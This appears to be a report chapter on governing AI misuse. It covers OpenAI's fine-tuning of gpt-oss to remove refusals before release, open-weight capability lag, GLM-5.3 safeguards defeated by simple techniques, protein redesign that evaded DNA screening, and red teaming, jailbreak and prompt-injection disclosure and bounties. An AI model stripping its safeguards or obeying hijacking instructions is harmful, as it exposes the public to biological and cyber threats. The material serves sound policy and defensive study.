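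The researchers compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" on its scale of dangerous capability. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. They also compared gpt-oss with the best open-weight models of the time, all from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. In assessments of open models, "marginal risk" means the danger that a release adds to what is already available.

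### What the researchers found

Fine-tuning helped much more in biology than in hacking. The main results come from the paper and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Long questions about creating biological threats | The released model scored 0 because it refused; the fine-tuned version beat an expert baseline of about 20% |
| Finding faults in published laboratory procedures | Every model scored below the median PhD scientist (42%) |
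| Finding faults in unpublished laboratory procedures | Every model scored below a strong PhD scientist (36.4%) |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | The fine-tuned version scored 3 percentage points below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | Every model scored 0% without hints |

The first row shows why counting refusals is not enough. A tester who checked only the released model would have given a perfect safety score to a system that could outscore experts on the same questions after some retraining.

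Removing refusals could add less in hacking, because the original model had never refused the puzzles. Web search also helped little, and the fine-tuned version did not try it in 74% of attempts. Most failures came from general mistakes, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching downloaded code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

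In the paper, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how and lower than o3 on the other biology tests. In OpenAI's model card, o3 scored higher on that test too. The paper's results come from a near-final version of gpt-oss, which probably explains the difference, and a one-point gap in either direction means little.

Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but on most tests at least one other came close. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests and found that it scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1. The team had not fine-tuned the other models, which would probably have raised their scores, so the comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead.

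### The outside review

OpenAI showed its method, including unpublished details of the training data, to SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked as urgent. For instance, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and wrote the test that uses unpublished procedures, so the model could not have seen the answers online.

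According to METR's own account (2025), OpenAI accepted only recommendations about catastrophic risk that its staff could carry out in 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish the account. OpenAI asked for one substantial cut, a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, and METR said its conclusions had not changed.

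METR's main remaining concern was that nobody outside OpenAI knew the threshold for "High". o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, so much depended on how OpenAI treated the exception, a test on published laboratory procedures. One reviewer had suggested dropping that test from the criteria as an imperfect measure of real laboratory work, but OpenAI refused because this would leave a major gap. When METR asked for the criteria, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but did not say what they were.

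This process was still far more open than Salesforce's 2019 review of CTRL, whose answers remained confidential. Readers can see what the reviewers asked for and why OpenAI rejected some of their requests, but not how close the model came to the risk threshold.

### The decision to release

Sam Altman had said in July that the model needed more safety tests, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach "High" in biology or hacking. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their findings contributed to the decision to release the weights. They conceded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to everyone, but thought it would not advance them significantly.

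The appearance of Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 during testing helped the case for releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI had at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and it stood out less once the comparison included the two newer models.

The researchers also had to decide how much of their work to publish, since an attacker could learn from a paper on making a model dangerous. They described the training only in outline and kept the fine-tuned weights private.

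### Limits of the test

OpenAI could not take back the gpt-oss weights once it had published them, so it could not correct a wrong forecast after release the way it had with GPT-3. Its risk estimate had to remain accurate for as long as anyone kept a copy, even if people later used the model with tools that did not exist in 2025.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might not have reached the model's full capability, even with existing tools. Their training data was fairly small and included no real undiscovered software flaws. They gave the model a terminal and a browser, but other researchers had got better results by having several copies of a model work together on a task. An attacker might also train the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. There is some evidence that this would add little, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI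 model trained on twice as much biology text. The same finding suggests that the filtering gave very little protection.

In 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights it had published two months earlier, and changed only the later stages of training. The score on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn known flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4, according to the model card for *GLM-5.3*. Z.ai is a large company with its own research staff, so this does not prove that a criminal gang could do the same with gpt-oss. But it does mean that scores at release, even after a determined effort to raise them, are a poor guide to what better training methods will achieve later. METR noted that the review of gpt-oss had excluded anyone with more resources than the assumed attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model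 heavily for legitimate purposes and then published the result.

Judging releases by marginal risk has another weakness, which Wallace and colleagues themselves pointed out. Suppose that each new open model is two points more dangerous than the last, and that each developer calls two points negligible. After ten releases, the public has a model 20 points more dangerous, though no developer's decision looked reckless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same warning. A fixed limit on absolute danger would prevent this buildup. OpenAI's "High" threshold is such a limit, so it matters that outsiders could not inspect it.

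### How long can restricted access last?

Brundage and colleagues had asked how central access could keep working once other groups caught up. In February 2023, Meta tried a form of selective sharing, offering the weights of a language model called LLaMA to researchers who applied and were approved. About a week later, somebody posted them on the online forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. The restriction had depended on every recipient following the rules. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops, and a Stanford group had trained one to follow instructions for less than $600. In July, Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

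Outsiders no longer need a leak if other developers publish models that are nearly as good. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued that controlling which capabilities exist and who has them becomes less feasible as falling costs let more groups train models. They wanted to keep such controls, which on this view mainly gain time, but thought that society should also prepare for the capabilities to spread, for example by strengthening its defences against cyberattacks.

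Several organisations now measure that time. Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available on a given day and looks for the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly ahead of it. If the best open model on 1 May is roughly level with the best closed model of 1 January, the lag that day is four months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, makes a similar comparison for hacking alone, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later estimate for hacking.

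| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (2026) | 6 to 7 months |

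These figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's four-month lag would be six months if the open model had to outscore the closed one rather than come statistically close. The true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed laboratories sometimes don't release their best models. AISI, on the other hand, made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thought it had slightly underestimated them.

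Most of the estimates for 2026 fall between four and seven months, the same range Shevlane gave for the time gained by the staged release of GPT-2. But the delay in 2026 applied to models that could carry out long stretches of a network attack, while GPT-2 wrote mediocre fake news and most of the people it was kept from did not want it. AISI described the 2026 delay as a short window for defenders to prepare.

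### The case for open weights

Many of the benefits of open weights come from the same lack of control that creates the risk. A hospital or law firm can run the model on its own machines without sending private records to a provider. Users can adapt it to unusual tasks, and no company can alter or withdraw it once they depend on it. AISI warned about the danger, but it also relies on open weights for some safety research that it could not do through an interface.

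Open models are also often cheap. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but that model did not get as far. OpenAI suggested that gpt-oss could be especially useful in global health, where money is short and privacy matters, and reported that the larger model nearly matched o3 on a test of medical conversations.

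Whether open weights help defenders more than attackers is harder to settle. Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. For models that can hack, Papadatos has the stronger argument in the short run, since a defence works only after somebody has installed it. The objection applies much less to gpt-oss, which could not complete any simulated attack unaided. Its users got privacy, low cost and freedom to experiment, and the risk was small as far as anyone could measure.

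### Did later developers run similar tests?

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 without reporting any results on hacking or on the model's safeguards. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which reports tests run afterwards by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the model about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack with no stated bad purpose.

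This assessment differed from OpenAI's in two ways. It came three weeks after the release, so it could inform defenders but not affect the decision to release the model. CAISI also left the model's trained refusals in place, and warned that its results therefore showed only the minimum that a person could get out of GLM-5.2.

Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as a reason to delay open weights, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*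 (2026) reported. The weights came out in late August, after the promised date, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

The delay resembles what the 2018 report suggested, but there is little published evidence. Z.ai's model card gives detailed scores for hacking ability but no results from safety tests, let alone tests of a version deliberately made less safe. Z.ai said it had added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. A person who downloads the weights can run the model without the screening and monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing.

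Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, a competitor, soon reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in most of their simulated tests. In October, two months after the weights became public, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

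A test like OpenAI's is expensive, and a smaller developer may lack the staff and training systems to imitate a well-funded attacker. But Z.ai, which was worth about $65 billion in July 2026, could presumably have afforded one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, recommends that developers analyse the risks particular to open weights before release, rather than just reuse tests designed for closed models. No US rule required such an analysis. The White House had introduced a voluntary review of the hacking risks of certain closed models, but The Next Web reported that it did not yet cover open ones.

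## A protein-design paper held back for a fix

A team led by Microsoft researchers found a weakness in the software that checks orders for synthetic DNA. The team told the software's makers privately so they could correct it, tested the corrections, and published its paper in *Science* on 2 October 2025, about two years after the discovery. It still kept back some data and code, which researchers can request from a non-profit organisation. A laboratory that releases model weights usually has no single fix to wait for.

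*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* has 12 authors, including Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at Microsoft, and Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer. Most of the others work for biosecurity organisations, DNA suppliers or makers of screening software. They called their work the Paraphrase Project.

Biologists who want to study a protein often order the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. Many of these companies screen each order with software that looks for toxins and dangerous viruses, and check that the customer has a legitimate purpose. A harmful design cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it, so the order is a good point at which to block it. Wittmann, Horvitz and their colleagues showed that freely available AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the screening software often failed to recognise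 them.

### From discovery to publication

Horvitz was preparing a case study for an October 2023 workshop on AI and biosecurity when he asked Wittmann to look into the problem. *The Paraphrase Project*, the project's website, dates their first internal report to 27 October 2023. Two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to test their screening software on altered versions of one well-known toxin, and it missed them. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, ran 10,000 altered versions through its program. It caught almost none, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025).

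Horvitz showed the report to a few trusted people. Greg McKelvey, then a biosecurity official at the White House, advised him not to distribute it. The team decided it could bring in anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours, reasoning that such people were already close enough to the problem.

Wittmann recalled in a Microsoft Research podcast that all the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two. But that patch dealt with one toxin, so the team built a larger test covering 72 proteins, and the software makers continued to improve their programs. In about July 2024 the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members in ten countries. Its members learned about the weakness and where to get the updated software at the same time.

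Before the repairs, results on the larger test varied widely, and some programs flagged hardly any of the altered proteins that seemed most likely to work. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in December 2024 that after the repairs the programs detected 97% of these proteins on average, which would still leave about 30 in every 1,000 undetected.

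The team used computer predictions to decide which designs were likely to work and never made any of them, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites a later laboratory study of harmless proteins. That study suggested that the design tools it tested might not be good enough to produce proteins that both worked and got past the updated software. This is reassuring about the tools of the time, but less so about later ones.

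The repair accounts for less than half of the two-year delay. About nine months passed between the internal report and the notice to the industry, and another 15 before *Science* published the paper. Wittmann said the team spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out what to publish and how. The December 2024 preprint disclosed the weakness but left out many details, so only those details remained unpublished during the last ten months.

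### How far the software comparison goes

In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz wrote that the research team was inspired by the way security researchers keep a zero-day vulnerability confidential until a patch is in place. He consulted Microsoft's security staff, who pointed the team towards the methods of computer emergency response teams such as CERT/CC.

Microsoft conceded in *The Paraphrase Project*, a feature article from October 2025, that the analogy was imperfect, because the team was looking for weaknesses that nobody was yet known to have exploited. Security researchers do that too, so this difference is small. A larger one is that a software patch usually closes a hole for good, while better design tools could reopen this one. The AI tools tested in the study were two years old by the time the paper came out. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who also chairs the consortium's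 board, wanted somebody to repeat the study every six months.

The patch also protects the public only where companies use it. Eight months after publication, Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) described most DNA screening as voluntary and uneven. A malicious customer could order from a supplier that screens poorly or not at all, where a patch for the best programs would make no difference. Microsoft supported a bill by the US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would make screening compulsory. The company had an obvious interest in a remedy that regulates DNA suppliers and not AI developers, but the weakness it described is real.

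### Who may see the withheld material

The team received conflicting advice about publication. Some experts wanted everything published so that others could check the work and build better defences. Others thought the possible consequences were too serious for anyone to share such information at all.

The Tech reported that *Science* rejected the first version because it described the study too vaguely for anyone to reproduce. The journal's reviewers wanted some of the sensitive details that the authors had left out, whereas conference ethics reviewers had sometimes asked AI researchers to release less. Horvitz was not surprised, since a description detailed enough for a scientist to repeat the work could also help an attacker.

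To solve the problem, the authors published more of the study and put the rest under the control of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva. For each item, they asked whether making it public would add to what a malicious person could already do with free tools. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS and a co-author, said this comparison let them restore a lot of information missing from the preprint.

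They sorted the remaining material into three levels of increasing concern:

- the altered protein sequences;
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software had caught;
- the code that produced and tested them.

Any researcher may apply by giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. Someone without a recognised institution can explain why. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality promise. Alexanian said most people with a good reason should get access, and that IBBIS would give its reasons to anyone it refused and let them respond. A university group building a new screening program, for instance, might ask for the second level to see what existing programs had missed.

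Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the arrangement indefinitely. The terms allow the material to be released if the danger passes, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. According to Horvitz, this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information.

The withheld material probably makes the most difference to people with moderate skill. Alexanian acknowledged that a person could assemble the software from open-source tools, and said only that having the finished sequences or code might make this easier. An expert without the material would lose some time, and a complete beginner who had it would still face the hard task of making a working protein in a laboratory.

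Readers also have to take more on trust. Some of the authors make or use the programs whose improvement they measured, and anyone who wants to check the 97% figure in detail has to apply to an organisation whose technical lead is also an author. The company that led the study provided the endowment. None of this suggests the result is wrong, and the expert committee provides some separation, but a gatekeeper with no stake in the paper would be more convincing.

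Other critics worry that restricting access to data could slow the response to an emergency. *Science* had also published a proposal to sort biological data into security levels. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, examines how such levels would have worked early in the pandemic. The risk of delay seems slight for a single set of test results, which few people would need in an emergency. It would grow if journals restricted many datasets, since a committee that handles a few requests a month might not cope with hundreds in a week.

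### The institution imagined in 2018

The Paraphrase Project achieved much the same result as the coordinating body that Brundage and colleagues had imagined, but without setting one up.

| The body imagined in 2018 | What happened with the Paraphrase Project |
|---|---|
| It balances the interests of everyone affected | The authors consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, then agreed a plan with *Science* |
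| It holds the paper back | The authors held it back voluntarily |
| It waits for safety measures or a secure way to deploy the work | The authors waited for updated screening software, then arranged controlled access to the remaining data and code |
| It protects the authors' claim to have been first | The authors had a dated internal report and a preprint, but no outside guarantee |

The missing guarantee did no harm because nobody else published first. The software makers and DNA suppliers, who might otherwise have objected or competed, became allies as co-authors who shared credit for the repair. If an unconnected laboratory had announced the same weakness in early 2024, Microsoft's researchers would have lost credit for finding it first, and the industry would have had less time to prepare.

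A large company can let two of its scientists wait two years for a paper, but a doctoral student who needs publications to get a job would find that much harder. The student would also be less able to reach a DNA supplier's chief executive by phone or pay for a permanent access scheme. A coordinating body would help researchers like this most. Alexanian offered IBBIS as a partner for such cases and hoped to help AI developers warn the right people before publishing. Wittmann hoped that the next team, with an example to follow, would not need a year and a half.

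The access scheme is also close to the 2018 report's idea of selective sharing. But Microsoft's description mentions only agreements, not the random inspections the report suggested, so IBBIS may find it hard to tell whether an approved user has passed the files on.

Despite the resemblance, "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" has no documented influence on the project. None of its 26 authors worked on the *Science* paper. In its accounts of the project, Microsoft credits computer security and does not mention the 2018 report, and the team's 2026 follow-up does not cite it.

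### A warning with no fix to wait for

Three years earlier, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that uses AI to look for new drugs, had found a danger that nobody could patch. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the organisers of an international conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company in 2020 to speak about how people might misuse such software. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, two of its scientists, had spent years predicting toxicity so that drug developers could avoid it. They had not thought about misuse before, although they had worked on neurotoxins and Ebola.

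As an experiment, they set their software to look for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it proposed tens of thousands, including known chemical weapons, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review. The scientists didn't make any of the molecules, so the review treats the experiment as evidence that drug-design software is easy to redirect and draws no conclusion about how poisonous the new molecules would be.

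Urbina, Ekins and two colleagues published a short comment about this in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. According to Ekins's *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, they left out details of the method, though the journal's reviewers could see them. The comment does not cite the 2018 report either, but it cites OpenAI's GPT-3 paper and the study of NeurIPS impact statements by Prunkl and colleagues.

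The Microsoft team could ask a few software makers to improve their programs and then measure whether they had. But Urbina and his colleagues had found no fault in any product. Their software followed their instructions, and no company could issue an update that would make the full method safe to publish. In a passage quoted in Law in Action's *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Produce Better Chemical Weapons*, they asked, without knowing the answer, whether anyone could lock such tools away, monitor downloads or restrict sales.

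No fix was coming, so delaying publication would have achieved little unless somebody used the time to develop a defence, and few people would have tried without a warning. Publishing the warning without the method was a reasonable choice, although it also told malicious people that the idea was worth trying. Controlled access could have let more scientists check the work, but it would not have provided a defence. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* later discussed a partial safeguard, hiding some of the chemical data that people could use to build harmful models.

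In 2022, *When All Research Is Dual Use*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, responded to the comment by arguing that good intentions and better training were not enough to deal with such threats, and that policymakers had to consider the social setting in which scientists work. The later success with DNA screening supports this. The Microsoft team was careful, but it also had support that Urbina and his colleagues lacked: an industry consortium that could spread the news, suppliers that already checked their customers, and money for a gatekeeper.

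### Reuse in 2026

Wittmann and colleagues, the same 12 authors plus one, used the IBBIS scheme again in July 2026 for a follow-up study in a different journal, *Frontiers in Bioengineering and Biotechnology*. They withheld the supplementary data as a potential hazard, and researchers can apply to IBBIS for access. Another journal has now accepted the arrangement, but this second use doesn't yet show that unrelated scientists want to adopt it. Alexanian said in 2025 that IBBIS was already talking to other groups about doing the same for their data.

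In January 2026 NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposed similar controls for the design tools themselves in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. It recommends matching the level of access to each tool's risk, while keeping access fair for legitimate scientists. The framework would restrict the software, whereas the IBBIS scheme restricts only what researchers learned by testing defences against it. Many existing design tools are already free to download, so the framework could do more about future tools than about the ones Wittmann used in 2023.

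## Red teaming, flaw reports and bounties

The DNA-screening researchers borrowed private disclosure from computer security. Brundage and colleagues had also wanted AI developers to consider that field's red teaming, its bounties for reported flaws, and its groups in which companies warn one another about attacks. The largest AI companies now use all of these practices in some form, though each changed when it was adapted to AI.

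*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) is the best-documented link between the 2018 suggestions and later practice. Ten of the malicious-use report's 26 authors helped write it, including Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and Peter Eckersley. The 2020 report turned many of the 2018 questions into recommendations that AI developers run red-team exercises, try out bounties and share more information about incidents. The purpose shifted from mainly preventing the misuse of AI to finding ways for outsiders to check what developers said about their own systems.

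### Red teaming

Brundage and colleagues described red teaming in which attackers test an organisation's working practices as well as its systems, sometimes against a "blue team" that tries to stop them. They thought it would be especially well suited to hacking with AI and to attacks on machine learning systems. Researchers had published many theoretical attacks on machine learning, but had barely begun to test systems in everyday use. Brundage and colleagues asked who should run the exercises, how to share the lessons without teaching attackers, and whether a red team could find most of the serious flaws.

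By 2020 more company laboratories had red teams, but few AI developers employed people with the right expertise. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* suggested forming a community of red-team professionals from different organisations, which would let smaller companies share the cost. It also warned that if everyone adopted the same methods, they might all miss the same flaws and feel safer than they were.

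Within three years, red teaming had become a normal step before releasing a large model. OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to probe GPT-4 before launching it in March 2023, and used some of their findings to train the model to refuse more requests, such as those about making dangerous chemicals. That July, seven companies promised the White House that insiders and outsiders would red-team their models before release.

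In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their red-team results to the government. It defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", usually done by dedicated red teams using adversarial methods. The 2020 report had defined a red team exercise as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often done by dedicated red teams with an attacker's mindset and methods. The order cites no sources, but the wording is similar enough to suggest that its drafters used the 2020 report or a text derived from it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

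The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to carry out adversarial testing and document it. The code of practice for such models, published in July 2025, lists red teaming as one suitable method. Under the code, developers should also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have a legal duty to test.

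As red teaming spread, its meaning narrowed. A red team of the kind Brundage and colleagues described might send an engineer a convincing email to test how easily a thief could reach the company's files. An AI red team usually sends a model requests to see whether it will help with something dangerous. Both kinds of test matter, because a thief who copies the model's weights can train away the refusals that the second kind checks.

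The older kind of red teaming continues. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security company, would join its own staff in attacking the company's defences, with OpenAI's models as their main tool. This combines the two subjects from 2018 in an unexpected way.

Developers do not seem to rely on red teams to find most serious flaws. OpenAI offers selected outside researchers a large reward for defeating the biological safeguards of models that its own testers have already examined. A red team can prove that a flaw exists, but one that finds nothing may only have run out of time, which makes the result a weak justification for releasing a model.

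### Reporting a flaw in a model

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI researchers should privately warn developers about a flaw before publishing it, and if so, who should receive the warning, how much notice to give, and what the equivalent of a patch would be. They also asked whether people should presume every AI system vulnerable until somebody proved it secure, which would make private warnings unnecessary. Two years later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* said that AI still had no norms comparable to those for zero-days.

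Patching the flaw is the hardest part. The programmers of the invented photo viewer could repair it with a few lines of code, but nobody can point to the lines that make a language model misbehave. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT could reveal text it had memorised in training, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later, much as a security researcher would. They pointed out that blocking their method would not fix the weakness, because the memorised text would still be in the model. Developers can retrain a model or add a filter, but a differently worded prompt may still get through, and a stricter filter may block harmless requests, as players of *AI Dungeon* discovered.

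A single flaw can also affect many companies' models, because developers use similar methods and data. In July 2023 Andy Zou, Matt Fredrikson and colleagues reported that attacks developed on freely downloadable models often also worked on commercial ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A dozen developers may therefore need to know about the same jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, a non-profit supported by large AI companies helped notify researchers at other firms, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

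People who find a flaw often don't know whom else to tell. Suppose a nurse finds that a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice. A start-up built the chatbot using one company's model, which runs on another company's computers. The start-up's instructions may be at fault, or the model may be, in which case hundreds of other products have the same problem. If the model has open weights, its developer can publish a better version but cannot update copies already downloaded. Warning everyone affected also makes details of the flaw more likely to leak.

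In March 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for such reports in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The authors included specialists in software security, machine learning, law and policy. They made three recommendations:

- Researchers would report flaws on a standard form, giving details such as the version of the system and how to reproduce the problem, and would follow agreed rules while testing.
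- Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws, including ones that are not security holes, and would promise legal protection to researchers who followed the rules.
- A shared coordination centre would pass each report to everyone it concerned, including other developers with similar models.

The third recommendation would give AI something like CERT/CC, in response to the 2018 report's question about whom to notify. It would have let the nurse send one report without first working out which company was responsible.

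Researchers need the legal protection because developers' terms of use often forbid things testers have to do, such as trying to get harmful answers. A company could close an honest tester's account or sue. Longpre and many of the same colleagues had already called in 2024 for a "safe harbour", a promise by developers not to punish good-faith research. They argued that fear of such penalties discouraged independent testing.

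The EU's code of practice contains a version of this promise. Companies that sign it agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, such as leaving users' private data alone. They may ask an evaluator to delay publication, but normally for no more than 30 business days. That is about as long as the delay in the photo viewer example, though a developer may not have a complete fix by then. The delay can still be useful if it gives the developer time to block the most dangerous uses.

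A broad reporting scheme would also create work. Computer security engineers already receive more reports than they can handle, and far more kinds of behavior count as flaws in a chatbot than in a photo viewer. A standard form would help staff sort the reports, but someone would still have to decide whether rude answers, biased answers and instructions for making poison should go in the same queue.

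Presuming that every model is vulnerable would be sensible for a hospital or bank deciding how far to trust one. The presumption is a weaker argument for publishing a jailbreak immediately, because a criminal who knows that some method must exist still saves time if a researcher supplies one that works.

### Bounties

Brundage and colleagues asked whether the bounties that software companies pay for privately reported flaws would extend to AI, and whether governments or charities might pay where a developer would not. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* later recommended that developers try bounties for bias and safety problems. It argued that a developer might pay for a report even when no fix was ready, because warning users is valuable in itself.

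The first AI bounties were for finding bias. In July 2021 Twitter offered rewards for finding biases in its photo-cropping program. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), again co-written by Avin and Brundage, cited this as an early example. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) cites the 2020 report and documents later contests, including one run by the US Department of Defense.

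The larger and more regular rewards now go to people who find security flaws or ways to misuse a model.

| Programme | Who can take part | What it pays for | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Public | Flaws in its infrastructure and products | $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Public | Mainly hijacked agents, leaked company information and ways around account controls | Not given at launch |
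| OpenAI biology bounty | Private | Jailbreaks that defeat its whole set of biological safety questions | $50,000 |
| Google AI bounty | Public | Flaws in its AI products | $30,000 with multipliers |
| Anthropic safeguards bounty (2025) | By invitation | Jailbreaks that work across many topics, tested on safeguards not yet released | $25,000 |

Bounties have risen quickly. OpenAI's top reward for a security flaw was $20,000 until 2025, when the company raised it to $100,000, according to its *Security on the path to AGI*. The top payout, for exceptional critical findings, is now $172,000 with bonuses, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. In July 2026 OpenAI doubled its biology reward and extended that bounty from a single model to a continuing programme. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in the round described in its *Model safety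 bug bounty*, then raised the maximum for the round described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reported that Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports about its AI products before it launched a separate programme for them in October 2025. That is a substantial sum for independent researchers, though very little for Google.

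The two public programmes designed for AI both exclude jailbreaks, the flaw most people associate with chatbots. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google also excludes prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in text the model will read. OpenAI pays for prompt injections that let an attacker take over someone else's agent, a program that acts on a user's behalf. OpenAI (2026) announced its safety bounty in March to complement its security bounty, and said it might also reward other flaws that lead directly to harm if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

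That condition explains much of how bounties changed when AI companies adopted them. The companies' public offers concentrate on flaws that resemble software bugs, where someone can fix the problem and close the case. Jailbreaks have no such final fix, and a public offer might bring in thousands of variations on the same trick. Companies therefore reserve jailbreak rewards for selected testers and for the most dangerous subjects. This is practical, but it lets the company choose who looks for flaws, and it drops the 2020 report's idea of paying for a warning even when nobody knows how to fix the problem.

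OpenAI's safety bounty also excludes hijackings that work less than half the time. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, objects that a much less reliable flaw could do serious damage. A malicious web page that hijacks one in 20 visiting agents would not qualify, but it would take over about 500 of the first 10,000 agents that read it.

Companies need some standard for accepting flaw reports, because a model can give different answers to the same request and staff have to confirm each report. Anthropic, for example, pays for security reports only if they contain enough detail to reproduce the flaw. But even a low success rate can be reproducible, since a researcher could show that an attack worked 50 times in 1,000 attempts and the company could repeat the trial.

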